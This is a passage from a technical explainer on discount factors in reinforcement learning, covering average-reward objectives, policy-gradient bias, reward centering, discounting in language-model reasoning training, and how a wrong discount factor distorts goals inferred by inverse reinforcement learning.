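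Discounted algorithms don't always maximize average reward, as a small example from the same paper shows. An agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right, which gives 2 on the fifth step. Either way it returns to the choice after five steps, so the average rewards per step are 0.2 and 0.4. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learns the discounted value of each action in each state and takes the action with the highest value. It goes right only if 2γ⁴ > 1, or γ > 0.84.

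| γ = 0.5 | Value at the choice | Average value over visited states |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1.03 | 0.4 |
| Always right | 0.13 | 0.8 |

The average is higher for going right because an agent that goes right spends part of its time in states just before a reward of 2. Q-learning compares only the values at the choice itself and ignores how often each action will bring the agent to those states.

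### What if the start state is fixed?

A designer can specify the agent's starting state, or a probability for each possible one, and rank policies by their expected discounted value from there. This also gives one number per policy, so the title of Naik and colleagues' paper is too strong if taken literally. Dewanto and Gallagher describe this expected value as the objective of discounted policy-gradient methods.

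Naik and colleagues consider this objective and reject it for continuing tasks, because the agent may never see its start states again. Suppose the first part to reach the sorting machine is always small. At γ = 0.5, "always right" is worth 1.3 from the start and "always left" 0.7, so the objective favours "always right", even though that policy puts 70 percent of all later parts in the wrong bin. At γ = 0.99, the first 1,000 steps carry more than 99.99 percent of the total weight. For a controller that makes 15 decisions a second, that is the first 67 seconds, even if it then runs for years. A controller with a table can act well both in the first minute and later. A small network may have to do worse in one period to do better in the other, and this objective favours the first minute.

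Whether that is a fault depends on where γ comes from. If γ is the real probability that the process survives another step, early steps deserve more weight because the machine is more likely to reach them. The argument therefore applies only to artificial discounting, not to inherent discounting.

Average reward can also depend on the start state. The derivation of g/(1−γ) assumed that the agent's long-run visits don't depend on where it began. This isn't true in the corridor: if an agent stays at the end where it starts, its gain depends on which end that is. Gain works best as a goal when the agent keeps returning to the same situations under any reasonable policy. The continuing tasks that Naik and colleagues list are mostly like this: routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's stock and controlling the temperature of a data centre.

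### The factor that policy-gradient programs leave out

Most policy-gradient programs follow the gradient of neither objective. For the discounted value from the start state, the gradient is the expected sum, over all steps t, of

γᵗ × (the parameter change that makes the action at step t more likely) × (the discounted value of that action)

The discount factor appears twice. Inside the action's value, it gives less weight to rewards that come long after the action. The γᵗ in front gives less weight to actions late in the episode. Most programs keep the discounted value and drop the γᵗ. Dropping it is practical because at γ = 0.99 an action at step 500 would otherwise count for less than 1 percent as much as an action at the start, and the agent would learn almost nothing about the later parts of its task.

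*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that researchers have often mistaken the shortened update for the gradient of the discounted objective, and treats it instead as a biased approximation of the undiscounted gradient. For continuing tasks, Dewanto and Gallagher write the gradient of the gain as the shortened update plus a second term, which measures how a change in the policy alters the states the agent visits. Programs ignore this term because it is hard to estimate. It fades as γ approaches 1, but in the left-or-right example at γ = 0.5, the shortened update pushes the agent left, and including the missing term would push it right.

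In 2014, Philip Thomas left open whether the shortened update might still be the gradient of some other sensible objective. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) answered the question with a two-step example. The agent first continues with probability x and otherwise stops. If it continues, it takes a reward of 1 with probability y and otherwise gets nothing. If x and y themselves are the parameters (the paper uses a smoother parameterization, with the same result), the x component of the shortened update is γy and the y component is x.

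If these were the slopes of some landscape, walking in a loop would bring the agent back to its original height. Take the loop that starts at x = 0, y = 0:

1. Raising x to 1 while y = 0 gains no height, because the slope is γ × 0.
2. Raising y to 1 while x = 1 gains 1.
3. Lowering x to 0 while y = 1 loses γ.
4. Lowering y to 0 while x = 0 changes nothing.

The agent is back where it started but 1−γ higher, which is impossible, so for any γ below 1, no function has these slopes. Kakade proved earlier that such an update is the exact gradient of a related discounted problem. The two results are consistent because the update is a gradient only while each state's weight stays fixed at how often the current policy visits it. Each update changes the policy, which changes those visits and therefore the problem.

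Nota and Thomas's second example shows that the shortened update can lead to a bad policy, which doesn't follow merely from its not being a gradient. One parameter sets the probability of choosing action 1 in every state, and γ = 0. At the first step, action 1 gives 2 more reward than action 2. At the second, it gives 4 less, but it leads to a third reward large enough that the last two rewards total 98 instead of −98. Action 1 is therefore better under both the undiscounted objective and the discounted one, which at γ = 0 counts only the first reward. The shortened update adds the immediate differences at both steps, 2 − 4 = −2, so it moves the policy toward always choosing action 2. The total return ends near −99, when 99 was possible.

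A discount factor of 0 is extreme, and with these rewards the failure disappears once γ exceeds 0.01. But the same failure can occur at γ = 0.9 if action 1 pays 2 more at the first step, 902.1 less at the second and 1,000 more at the third. Action 1 is then better by 99.9 in total and by 0.11 in discounted value, but the update still pushes the policy away from it, because 2 − 902.1 + 0.9 × 1,000 = −0.1. This example needs fine tuning, and for rewards arranged like this, the range in which the update goes against both objectives narrows as γ approaches 1. That may be why practitioners seldom notice the problem.

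Nota and Thomas also reviewed eight papers behind the algorithms in a popular software library. Only one of the eight acknowledged leaving out the factor, and two made false statements about the gradient.

In actor-critic algorithms, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates values. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, asked why dropping the γᵗ factor works well in practice. They suggest that even if the goal is discounted, training on late states with full weight may help the network learn useful features. They also built tasks in which the rewards change sign after a certain step, so that what the agent learns late in the episode is misleading early on. The correct update, which keeps γᵗ, did better in those tasks.

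### Subtracting the average reward

Naik and colleagues (2019) also objected to discounting on practical grounds. An agent needs a high γ to find the long-run policy, but most discounted algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) found a simple remedy for part of this instability.

The discounted value of a state is g/(1−γ), where g is the average reward per step, plus the bias and a small remainder. The g/(1−γ) term is the same in every state, so it doesn't affect which action is best, but the learner still has to learn it. In a loop of three states where one step pays 3 and the others pay nothing, the values at γ = 0.99 are about 101, 99 and 100. A 1 percent error in one of them is about as large as the differences the agent needs to detect. If the learner subtracts the average reward of 1 from every reward, the values become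 about 1, −1 and 0.

For Q-learning this means one extra term. The algorithm changes its estimate Q(s,a) in proportion to

r − c + γ × max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

where c is a running estimate of the average reward. Ordinary Q-learning has c = 0. Setting γ = 1 and keeping c gives an average-reward method, so reward centering connects the two approaches.

The paper's main test is a queue in which the agent decides whether each incoming job may use one of a limited number of servers. Jobs pay 1, 2, 4 or 8, depending on their priority. After training, the typical size of the values the agent had learned was as follows:

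| γ | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 268 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434 | 0.51 |

The uncentered values at γ = 0.999 should be about ten times those at 0.99, so the uncentered learner's estimates were only about halfway to that level when training ended. Its average reward also got worse at high discount factors, over a wide range of learning rates. With centering, performance kept improving as γ increased to 1.

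The results were similar on two control tasks, moving a puck to changing targets and balancing a pendulum. In a game of catching falling fruit, a simple learner without centering also did well at high γ. But when the researchers subtracted 2 from every reward, though this doesn't change the best policy, its performance varied a lot, while the centered learner was unaffected. Some of the trouble that people attribute to long horizons therefore comes from where zero falls on the reward scale.

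Centering doesn't make a short-sighted agent far-sighted. In the left-or-right example, a centered learner with γ = 0.8 still goes left, because subtracting a constant from every reward in a continuing task doesn't change the ranking of policies. Centering also doesn't remove the noise that comes with a long horizon. The evidence for it comes mostly from small problems. Two of the main tests used neural networks, and the paper describes its results with PPO on simulated robots as preliminary.

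In tasks that end, centering can change the goal. An agent that gets −1 per step until it reaches a target should get there as quickly as possible. But its average reward is −1, and centering subtracts that average, so every reward becomes zero and all policies look equally good.

These results strengthen the case for average reward in continuing tasks whose goal contains no discounting. With average reward, the designer doesn't have to guess a safe γ, and the change to the program is small. The results don't help if the process may end, because the discount factor then belongs in the goal. They also don't help if one bad choice can permanently keep the agent from reaching better states, because average reward is then hard to learn and ignores everything that happens before the agent settles into its long-run behavior.

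### Trained with one discount factor, scored with another

Most Atari agents train with γ near 0.99. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) points out that researchers report the undiscounted total reward per episode, up to a step limit, which most of the agents aren't optimizing. The guidance factor, used in training, is 0.99 and the evaluation factor, used in scoring, is 1, though papers seldom describe them in these terms. Castro recommends that papers state both factors and use the same evaluation factor for every algorithm in a comparison. Without a shared evaluation factor, we can't say which of two policies is better if their agents trained with different discount factors.

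Like discounting, reward clipping makes what these agents pursue differ from how people score them. Training usually limits each reward to between −1 and 1, so a 1,000-point bonus counts no more than a single point.

Dewanto and Gallagher argue that average reward is closer than discounted reward to the usual score, which is the total reward in a test run. If every run lasts equally long, the total is proportional to the average per step. To score an agent on the discounted objective, testers would have to stop each run at random with probability 1−γ at every step, which they don't do. The argument is good when applied to robots that run for a fixed 1,000 steps, but weaker for games in which better players survive longer, because a shorter game can have a higher average reward but a lower total.

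Zhang and colleagues tested whether training with γ = 1 improves the undiscounted score, using PPO on simulated robots and averaging 30 runs per setting. They left out γᵗ throughout and varied only the critic's discount factor between 0.95 and 1. The best value was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually lowered the score.

Less noise explains part of the benefit, but probably not all of it. In a further test, they reduced the noise by trying several actions from the same state in the simulator and training the critic on the average of the outcomes. This mostly did no harm at γ = 0.99, but it clearly lowered performance in four of six tasks at γ = 1. Averaging could only hurt if the critic's estimates were poor for states outside its training data, so they conclude that values over a long horizon are harder for a network to represent. This resembles Petrik and Scherrer's finding in Tetris, where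 a lower γ helped a program whose features couldn't express the values well.

A different set of experiments favours γ = 1, but only for one way of designing the reward. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, trained agents to adjust a setting of a genetic algorithm while it ran. They suspected that the usual γ of 0.99 was too low, because good runs took about 67 steps on small problems and 150 on problems twice that size. The table shows the running time that their neural-network version of Q-learning achieved on the largest problems, divided by problem size (lower is better):

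| γ | Original reward | Reward with a negative constant added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.21 | 7.26 |
| 0.99 | 8.62 | 5.99 |
| 0.9998 | 6.13 | 6.37 |
| 1 | 6.03 | 6.28 |

The best possible policy takes 5.75. With the original reward, the agent needed a γ of almost 1 to come near this. With the negative constant, which encourages the agent to explore, the standard 0.99 worked best. The reversal may have happened because these runs end. At γ = 1 the constant penalizes every remaining step equally, so the agent may learn to save steps at the expense of running time, whereas a lower γ limits the total penalty. PPO didn't benefit in the same way, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute its trouble at γ = 1 to high variance.

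### Discounting in the training of language models

When language models learn to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, each step is usually one token, a word or a piece of a word. A checker gives a reward of 1 at the end if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Every answer has a maximum length, so total reward is finite without discounting, and at γ = 1 the expected return is the model's accuracy. But this objective doesn't reward brevity, and long reasoning is slow and costs money.

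In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) lowered γ for this reason. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. They didn't discount the separate reward for correct formatting or include the final answer's tokens in K, because discounting the whole response made models drop required tags or shorten the answer itself.

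If p is a policy's accuracy and L the average length of its correct answers, its discounted value for γ close to 1 is approximately

p × [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)]

Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest correct answers. When γ is further from 1, the model may trade accuracy for brevity. At γ = 0.999, for instance, saving 50 tokens makes up for a drop in accuracy from 90 to 86 percent. They therefore lowered γ only as far as they could without reducing accuracy on the training problems.

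| Model and test | Accuracy at γ = 1 | Tokens | Accuracy at γ below 1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, school mathematics | 91.1% | 218 | 91.1% | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, competition problems | 24.5% | 328 | 24.8% | 258 |
| Phi-4, olympiad problems | 36.9% | 1,060 | 35.7% | 708 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 1,264 | 19.3% | 800 |

Responses became 13 to 43 percent shorter across all the tests, and accuracy mostly stayed about the same. The seemingly large improvement on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than two more correct answers, because that contest has only 30 problems. In separate runs with a smaller model, lowering γ further kept shortening the responses and eventually reduced accuracy.

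Unlike the 0.99 used for Atari agents, this discount factor reflects something the designers want, but only partly. A wrong answer gets zero reward whatever its length, so discounting gives the model no direct reason to keep its failed attempts short. Ayoub and colleagues treat a small penalty per token as equivalent to discounting, but that penalty would also apply to wrong answers. Under discounting, a model that would otherwise get no reward does better to reason for thousands more tokens, even for a tiny chance of success. With a per-token penalty, it does better to stop once the penalty for further reasoning exceeds the expected reward.

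## What goes wrong when a goal is inferred from behaviour with the wrong discount factor?

So far the designer has known the rewards. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an analyst instead watches someone act and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. A wrong discount factor can be a serious problem when the analyst wants to know what the person is after, and not only to have a machine copy them.

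The analyst needs a behavioural model, meaning an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common:

- **Optimality.** The person always takes a best action.
- **Boltzmann rationality.** The person usually takes good actions, and the odds of choosing one action over another grow exponentially with the difference in their values.
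- **Maximal causal entropy.** The person maximizes discounted reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random.

All three contain a γ, which analysts typically choose somewhat arbitrarily. It is hard to establish afterwards which γ the person was actually using.

### Impatient, or not interested?

Suppose a person stands at the left end of the corridor, where staying gives 0.05 per step, and never sets off for the far end, 100 steps away. Staying is better if the far reward is less than 0.05/γ^100 per step. If the person's γ is 0.95, the analyst can infer only that the far reward is below 8.4, so the person may value the far place highly but be too impatient to walk there. An analyst who assumes a γ of 0.99 concludes that the far reward is below 0.14.

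Boltzmann rationality gives an exact estimate instead of a limit. Let the person commit once to staying or walking, with log-odds equal to the difference in value. If the true γ is 0.95 and the far reward is 1, staying is worth 1 and walking 0.12, so the person walks 29 percent of the time. The table shows what an analyst who knows the near reward would infer with different discount factors:

| Assumed γ | Far reward if the person always stays | Far reward if the person walks 29% of the time |
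|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | below 1,882 | −1,437 |
| 0.95 (correct) | below 8.4 | 1.00 |
| 0.97 | below 1.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | below 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.999 | below 0.055 | 0.054 |

If the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.99, they mistake the agent's impatience for a lack of interest and underestimate the far reward by a factor of nine. If they assume 0.9, staying is worth only 0.5, which is too little to explain the agent's clear preference for it, so they have to conclude that the far reward is strongly negative when it is positive.

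These errors matter once someone acts on the estimate. If an assistant could immediately move the person to either the far place or a third place that gives 0.2 per step, it would pick the third place, because it estimates the far place's reward at 0.11. The person would then get a fifth of what the far place gives.

### How wrong can the inferred reward be?

Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that none of the three models is robust to a wrong γ. Even with unlimited data, an analyst who uses the wrong γ has no guarantee that the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one. The Boltzmann and entropy models are robust to a wrong estimate of how random the person's choices are, because that error only scales all the rewards by the same factor.

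Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that an almost correct γ does not guarantee almost correct conclusions about the reward. Researchers had earlier presumed that it would lead to them, and left the question for later. Skalse and Abate measure error on a scale from 0 to 1. Two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart. Theorem 4 implies that, as long as actions have some effect on the next state, no bound below 0.5 on the error in the reward can hold in all cases, however small the error in γ. In the worst case, the inferred reward function may be no closer to the truth than an unrelated one.

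The proof relies on changes to the reward function that don't affect behaviour. Suppose an agent can go to its destination directly or by a detour that takes one more step. Now add 95 to the reward for the first step of the detour and subtract 100 from the reward for the second. For a person with γ = 0.95, this changes the detour's value by 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0, so it affects none of their choices. At γ = 0.99, it changes the value by 95 − 0.99 × 100 = −4, so a detour that was better by 1 is now worse by 3. Subtracting 95 from the first reward and adding 100 to the second would instead make the detour better by 5.

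The two people with these loans in their reward functions behave identically, so the analyst infers the same reward function for both. But if the loans are large enough to outweigh everything else, their actual reward functions rank policies in nearly opposite orders at γ = 0.99. The inferred function must therefore be about 0.5 or more away from at least one of the actual ones.

A smaller error in γ can do the same harm if the loan is larger. If the two discount factors are 0.9500 and 0.9501, a repayment of 40,000 gives the same difference of 4. This worst case is contrived, since few people's goals would include gains and losses of 40,000 that almost cancel, attached to a detour that is otherwise worth 1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis, in which a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. The corridor is better evidence that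 the problem occurs with ordinary rewards, though there an error of 0.0001 in γ would do almost no harm.

Restricting the possible reward functions can remove the bad pairs. The 2022 paper gives the example of a reward on a single transition, and says that γ then has no effect on which policies are optimal. This is true if nothing is random, but if a shortcut to the goal sometimes fails, the agent may have to choose between a faster policy and a safer one even with a single reward, and which one is optimal depends on γ.

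### Why a good fit is no warning

A model with the wrong γ can fit the data as well as one with the right γ. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, proved this for economic models of people who repeatedly choose among a few options, such as working or retiring. Without further assumptions, every discount factor fits their choices equally well. Even a model in which people ignore the future completely can reproduce the choices of people who plan far ahead.

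One can see this by constructing the rewards. Assume that the analyst knows how random the choices are and what one reference option is worth, and pick any γ:

1. How often people choose each option in a state reveals how much more or less it is worth to them than the reference option.
2. These frequencies, together with the reference option's rewards and the transition probabilities, give the total value of every option in every state.
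3. Subtracting γ times the expected value of the next state from an option's total value leaves its immediate reward.

For any discount factor γ, the procedure finds rewards that reproduce the observed choices exactly. With J states and K options, the data contain J(K−1) independent frequencies, which are only enough to determine the J(K−1) unknown rewards, not the discount factor as well.

### Changing the future but not the present

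The usual solution is an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some feature of the situation affects a person's future but not their immediate reward. If people respond to that feature, they must care about the future, and how strongly they respond is evidence about γ.

In the corridor, the analyst could use distance to identify the discount factor. Suppose the same person faces a second corridor, where the two places are as pleasant as before but the far one is only 50 steps away. With γ = 0.95 and a far reward of 1, the person now walks 63 percent of the time. An analyst who assumed γ = 0.99 and inferred a far reward of 0.11 would have predicted 86 percent. If the near reward is known, only γ = 0.95 fits the frequencies in both corridors.

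Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, describe a case from Medicare Part D, the American insurance scheme for prescription drugs. In the data they cite, patients paid 25 percent of their drug costs while their total for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. Below $2,510, a prescription costs the patient the same today whatever the running total is, but near that threshold it also brings the patient closer to paying full price. A forward-looking patient who is near the threshold late in the year cuts back before crossing it, while one who ignores the future changes behaviour only afterwards.

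Magnac and Thesmar had proved that one exclusion restriction can determine γ, but their restriction applies to a more complicated quantity than immediate reward. That quantity is the value of choosing an option now, then the reference option, then whatever is best, minus the value of choosing the reference option twice and then whatever is best. If this difference is the same in two states, and future prospects differ between the states in the right way, the equation for γ is linear and has a single solution. Abbring and Daljord object that it is hard to justify assuming the difference is the same in practice, and that researchers have often cited the result as if it covered immediate rewards.

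Under the more natural assumption that immediate rewards are equal, more than one discount factor may fit the data. In one of their examples, with three states and two options, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit equally well, though their effective horizons are 1.5 and 20 steps. This happens because the response depends on γ multiplied by the difference in future value, which also changes with γ. A person who gives little weight to a large future difference can behave like one who gives a lot of weight to a small one.

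Still, Abbring and Daljord prove that, under a mild condition on the data, an exclusion restriction leaves only finitely many candidate values of the discount factor γ below any limit short of 1, and sometimes only one. In a well-known study of when a manager replaces bus engines, a new engine resets the mileage to zero, so the future after a replacement doesn't depend on how worn the old engine was. This makes the equation for γ linear. But the exclusion restriction requires assuming that running a bus costs the same at two different mileages, which Abbring and Daljord call questionable. The analyst can also infer γ if the problem has a known last period and rewards don't change over time. Choices in the last period reveal the rewards, because there is no future left to consider, and choices in the period before can then reveal γ.

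Another advantage of exclusion restrictions is that data can contradict them. If no γ satisfies the restriction for the observed choice frequencies, the analyst knows that an assumption is wrong. But a false restriction can fit the data and give the wrong γ, so the analyst still needs independent reasons to believe the restriction.

Schneider's *Identification of Time Preferences* shows that an analyst can also determine γ from outside changes in how likely people are to have their choices restricted, without assuming what any option is worth. But people may not discount by a single γ. Someone with present bias applies an extra discount to everything that isn't immediate, which adds a second unknown parameter. According to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), the analyst then needs at least two exclusion restrictions.

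### When the wrong discount factor works better

However, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) found in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that deliberately using a γ below the demonstrator's often gives better results when there are few demonstrations.

Xu and colleagues generated four kinds of grid-based tasks, with ten environments of each kind. In two of the kinds, only a few goal squares gave rewards, and in the other two, the rewards depended on nearby objects. An expert acted optimally for γ = 0.99, and the learner saw a sample of the expert's actions. For each candidate γ, the learner inferred a reward function and then planned with that function and the same γ. They counted the states in which the resulting policy chose a different action from the expert's.

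The best γ was below 0.99 in all four tasks, for both of the IRL algorithms Xu and colleagues tested and for every amount of data. As the amount of data increased, the best γ fell sharply from a high starting value and then gradually rose again, whereas in Jiang and colleagues' planning experiments it simply rose. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very few demonstrations, a long horizon helps the learner guess what the expert would do in states the demonstrations don't cover. With somewhat more data, overfitting becomes the larger problem.

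They also prove a bound with the same two opposed terms as Jiang and colleagues' bound. Part of their explanation is again that a lower γ leaves fewer policies to choose from. When the rewards are unknown, that claim holds only if every candidate reward function has the same best immediate action in each state, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the argument about the number of policies.

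Xu and colleagues describe their result as an improvement in the learned reward function, but their experiments measured how well the learner copied the expert's actions. They didn't compare the learned rewards with the true ones. Their findings therefore don't conflict with those of Skalse and Abate, who assume unlimited data and ask whether the reward function alone ranks policies correctly. Both can be true because, as Magnac and Thesmar showed, a short-sighted model with suitably chosen rewards can reproduce far-sighted behaviour exactly.

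For the person in the corridor who always stays, a reward of 1 for standing still and 0 for moving, with γ = 0, predicts every action at the left end. But it is useless for predicting what the person would do if the far place were closer. If the person's true γ is 0.95 and the far reward is 1, they would walk up to 58 steps to reach it, while an agent with the inferred reward and γ = 0 would take none.

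For the same reason, the γ that gives the best imitation of the demonstrator is a poor estimate of the demonstrator's patience. Xu and colleagues recommend learning γ together with the rewards, by testing each candidate on a held-back 20 percent of the demonstrations. The policies chosen this way were almost as good as the best available, and better than those learned with γ = 0.99. But 0.99 was the expert's actual discount factor, so anyone who took the chosen value for the expert's own would have thought the expert more impatient than it was.

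Knowing the demonstrator's γ is also not enough if the learned rewards will be used by a planner with a different γ. Skalse and Abate point out that, even if the analyst made no mistake, none of the three models guarantees that the inferred reward function still has the right optimal policies after γ changes. A person with γ = 0.95 is indifferent to the loan of 95, so the analyst can't tell from their choices whether it is part of their goal. A planner with γ = 0.99 will have a preference, and whether it takes the detour depends on which of the equally well-fitting reward functions the analyst happened to choose.

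## How can a long-term goal be specified when the planner must discount?

A designer who writes down a goal knows what the evaluation factor should be, unlike an analyst watching someone else's behaviour. But the planner may still need a lower γ to finish its computation or cope with scarce data. The designer can check the planner's policy against the original goal, add the missing long-term information to the rewards, or let γ vary from state to state. Each method can fail in a different way.

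### Scoring the policy by the goal itself

The simplest approach is to treat γ as a setting of the algorithm and judge every policy by the evaluation criterion, as cross-validating γ does. This is easiest for tasks that either succeed or fail, because the goal is then to maximize the probability of success, which one can estimate by counting successes over repeated trials.

In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) study tasks in which the designer writes the goal, such as reaching a target before the episode ends without ever colliding, as a logical formula. The agent gets a reward of 1 at the end of the episode if it has satisfied the formula and 0 otherwise. At γ = 1, its expected return equals its probability of success.

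The effect of a lower γ depends on when episodes end. If every episode lasts H steps and the reward comes at the end, discounting multiplies every policy's return by the same γ^H, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. But designers usually stop an episode as soon as the agent succeeds or fails irrecoverably. A success at step T is then worth γ^T, which favours early success. Suppose one policy succeeds half the time, at step 10, and another always succeeds, at step 100. At γ = 0.99 their returns are 0.45 and 0.37, so the planner picks the less reliable policy.

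Since no episode is longer than H steps, every success keeps at least γ^H of its weight:

γ^H × P(success) ≤ discounted return ≤ P(success)

Adalat and colleagues use this to show that the discounted return is within ξ of the success probability, for every policy, if

γ ≥ (1−ξ)^(1/H)

For ξ = 0.01 and H = 1,000, γ must be about 0.99999, which gives an effective horizon of about 100,000 steps, a hundred times the length of the longest episode. The best policy under this γ has a success probability at most 0.01 below the highest possible. The bound is conservative, since any γ above 0.9923 ranks the two earlier policies correctly. But at γ = 0.99, γ^H is about 0.00004, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

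A planner that can handle γ = 1 doesn't need the bound, because returns in these tasks are finite anyway. Running every episode for the full H steps would also stop γ from affecting the ranking of policies. But with γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, discounting would divide every return by about 23,000, and a learner with noisy estimates may not be able to tell the policies apart.

Whatever γ the planner used, the designer can run the finished policy in new episodes and count the successes. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 episodes give the success probability to within 4.3 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. In one game that Adalat and colleagues tested, an agent had to succeed in at least 80 percent of episodes, where success meant collecting an apple without other players hitting it. It succeeded in 81.7 percent, but the interval ran from 77.4 to 86.0, so its true success rate could have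 been below 80 percent. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 18,000 episodes.

A test like this can reject a bad policy but doesn't produce a better one. It also takes as long as the goal takes to reach, which is a problem if the outcome is years away. A continuing task has no H to put into the formula, so the designer has to use the Blackwell threshold or the bounds on lost gain instead.

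### A value at the end of a short horizon

If the planner can't look far enough ahead, the designer can supply an estimate of what lies beyond its horizon. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use a heuristic h(s), which is a guess at the optimal long-term value of each state. The agent then solves a modified problem, with λ between 0 and 1:

new reward = r(s,a) + (1−λ)γ × (average of h over the next states)

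new discount factor = λγ

At λ = 1 this is the original problem. At λ = 0 the agent looks one step ahead and relies on h for everything after that.

If h is exactly right, a small λ does no harm. The next state's value has weight (1−λ)γ in the reward and λγ in the discounted future, and these add up to γ, as in the original problem.

In the corridor with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0, the agent looks only one step ahead. With exact values, the agent at the left end calculates 36.60 for walking and 36.29 for staying, so it starts the 100-step walk. But if h underestimates the next position's value by 0.32, less than 1 percent, the agent stays where it is.

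Adding the same error to every position has no effect, because only differences in h matter. A crude guess can therefore work. Setting h to −0.1 times the distance from the right end gives values far from the true ones, but the agent still reaches that end. At λ = 0, however, h alone determines the agent's long-term goal, so if the designer mistakenly measures distance from the middle of the corridor, the agent walks to the middle, stops, and never earns anything.

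Cheng and colleagues give an example with ten states in a row, where the best policy at γ = 0.9 always moves right. They halved the discount factor and tried two heuristics. The agent ended up with a bad policy when the heuristic was the value function of a short-sighted policy, but found the best policy when it was the value function of an agent that moves at random. The random agent earned less from the starting state than the short-sighted one, but its values rose and fell in the same places as the optimal values.

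It also matters whether h is too high or too low. Cheng and colleagues bound the loss by how much h underestimates the value of states on the best path and how much it overestimates the value of states the agent actually visits. An overestimate anywhere can attract the agent, while an underestimate does no harm in states the agent should avoid. They therefore recommend pessimistic heuristics when the designer estimates h from recorded data.

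They also raise λ toward 1 during training, so that the agent relies on the heuristic early on and eventually optimizes the original goal. In five simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs each, this mostly sped up learning, though the gain was minor in one task and the agent may have settled on a worse policy in another. In the task with the sparsest rewards, where an arm has to reach a target, the heuristic was based on the distance to the target, and the standard algorithm struggled to learn without it. In the other four, shortening the horizon by lowering γ in the same way, but with h = 0, brought no improvement, so the benefit came from the information in h.

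A planner that can never use λ = 1 doesn't get this protection. Its heuristic remains part of the goal, so the designer has to get the heuristic right.

### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

Potential-based reward shaping is an older method that also uses a guess h, but keeps the discount factor. It changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r + γh(s′) − h(s)

The added rewards cancel along any path, except for −h of the starting state. The agent gains γh(s′) on entering s′ and loses h(s′) one step later, when rewards are discounted by a further factor of γ. The remaining term is the same for every policy, so even a badly wrong h leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

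However, shaping alone does not shorten the planner's horizon. In the robot experiments, the standard algorithm performed worse with shaping than with the original reward. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is partly because shaping changes the scale of the rewards, to which such algorithms are sensitive. Lowering γ after shaping would shorten the horizon, but the added terms would no longer cancel, and errors in h could again change the best policy.

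The loan from the previous section is an example. Its gain of 95 and repayment of 100 are what shaping produces with γ = 0.95 if h is 100 halfway along the detour and 0 elsewhere. This is why the loan affects a planner with γ = 0.99 but not one with γ = 0.95. A designer who shapes rewards should use the planner's own γ in the formula and recompute the additions whenever that γ changes.

### Letting γ depend on the state and action

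*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) replaces the single γ with a discount factor for each transition, γ(s,a,s′), and weights a reward by the product of the factors on the way to it. This can represent hazards that differ between states. For the robot that might break, γ could be 0.95 on the stairs and 1 everywhere else. Variable factors can also divide a long task into shorter ones, because with a low factor at the end of a subtask, the planner doesn't have to weigh everything that follows.

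White demonstrates this with a taxi on a small grid, which has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. Each step costs 1. Turns cost a little extra, and twice as much with the passenger on board. White compared three ways of separating the pickup from the delivery, with γ = 0.99 elsewhere:

| Where the low factor applies | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.1 on the pickup itself | Best route, at a total cost of 7.7 |
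| 0 on the pickup itself | Delivers the passenger, at a cost of 8 |
| 0 whenever the taxi is at the pickup point with the passenger on board | Never delivers the passenger |

With a factor of 0.1, later costs keep a tenth of their weight, which is enough for the taxi to arrive facing the right way for the next leg. With a factor of 0, the taxi ignores the next leg and has to make more turns afterwards. In the last case, the taxi picks up the passenger, drives one square away, comes back, and repeats this forever. Every return to the pickup point cancels all later costs, so the planner calculates a cost of only 2.6 for going back, less than for driving to the destination.

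A small difference in the code between the last two rows turns a slightly inefficient taxi into a useless one. A designer who varies γ has to set many more numbers correctly, and a mistake in any of them can create a loophole like this.

### Preferences that no fixed γ can represent

There is also a theoretical argument for letting γ vary. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* asks which goals a rational designer could have, and finds that some of them don't fit a fixed γ. In its main example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down to the next path but can't climb back up. The designer assigns these values:

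| Starting path | Plan | Value |
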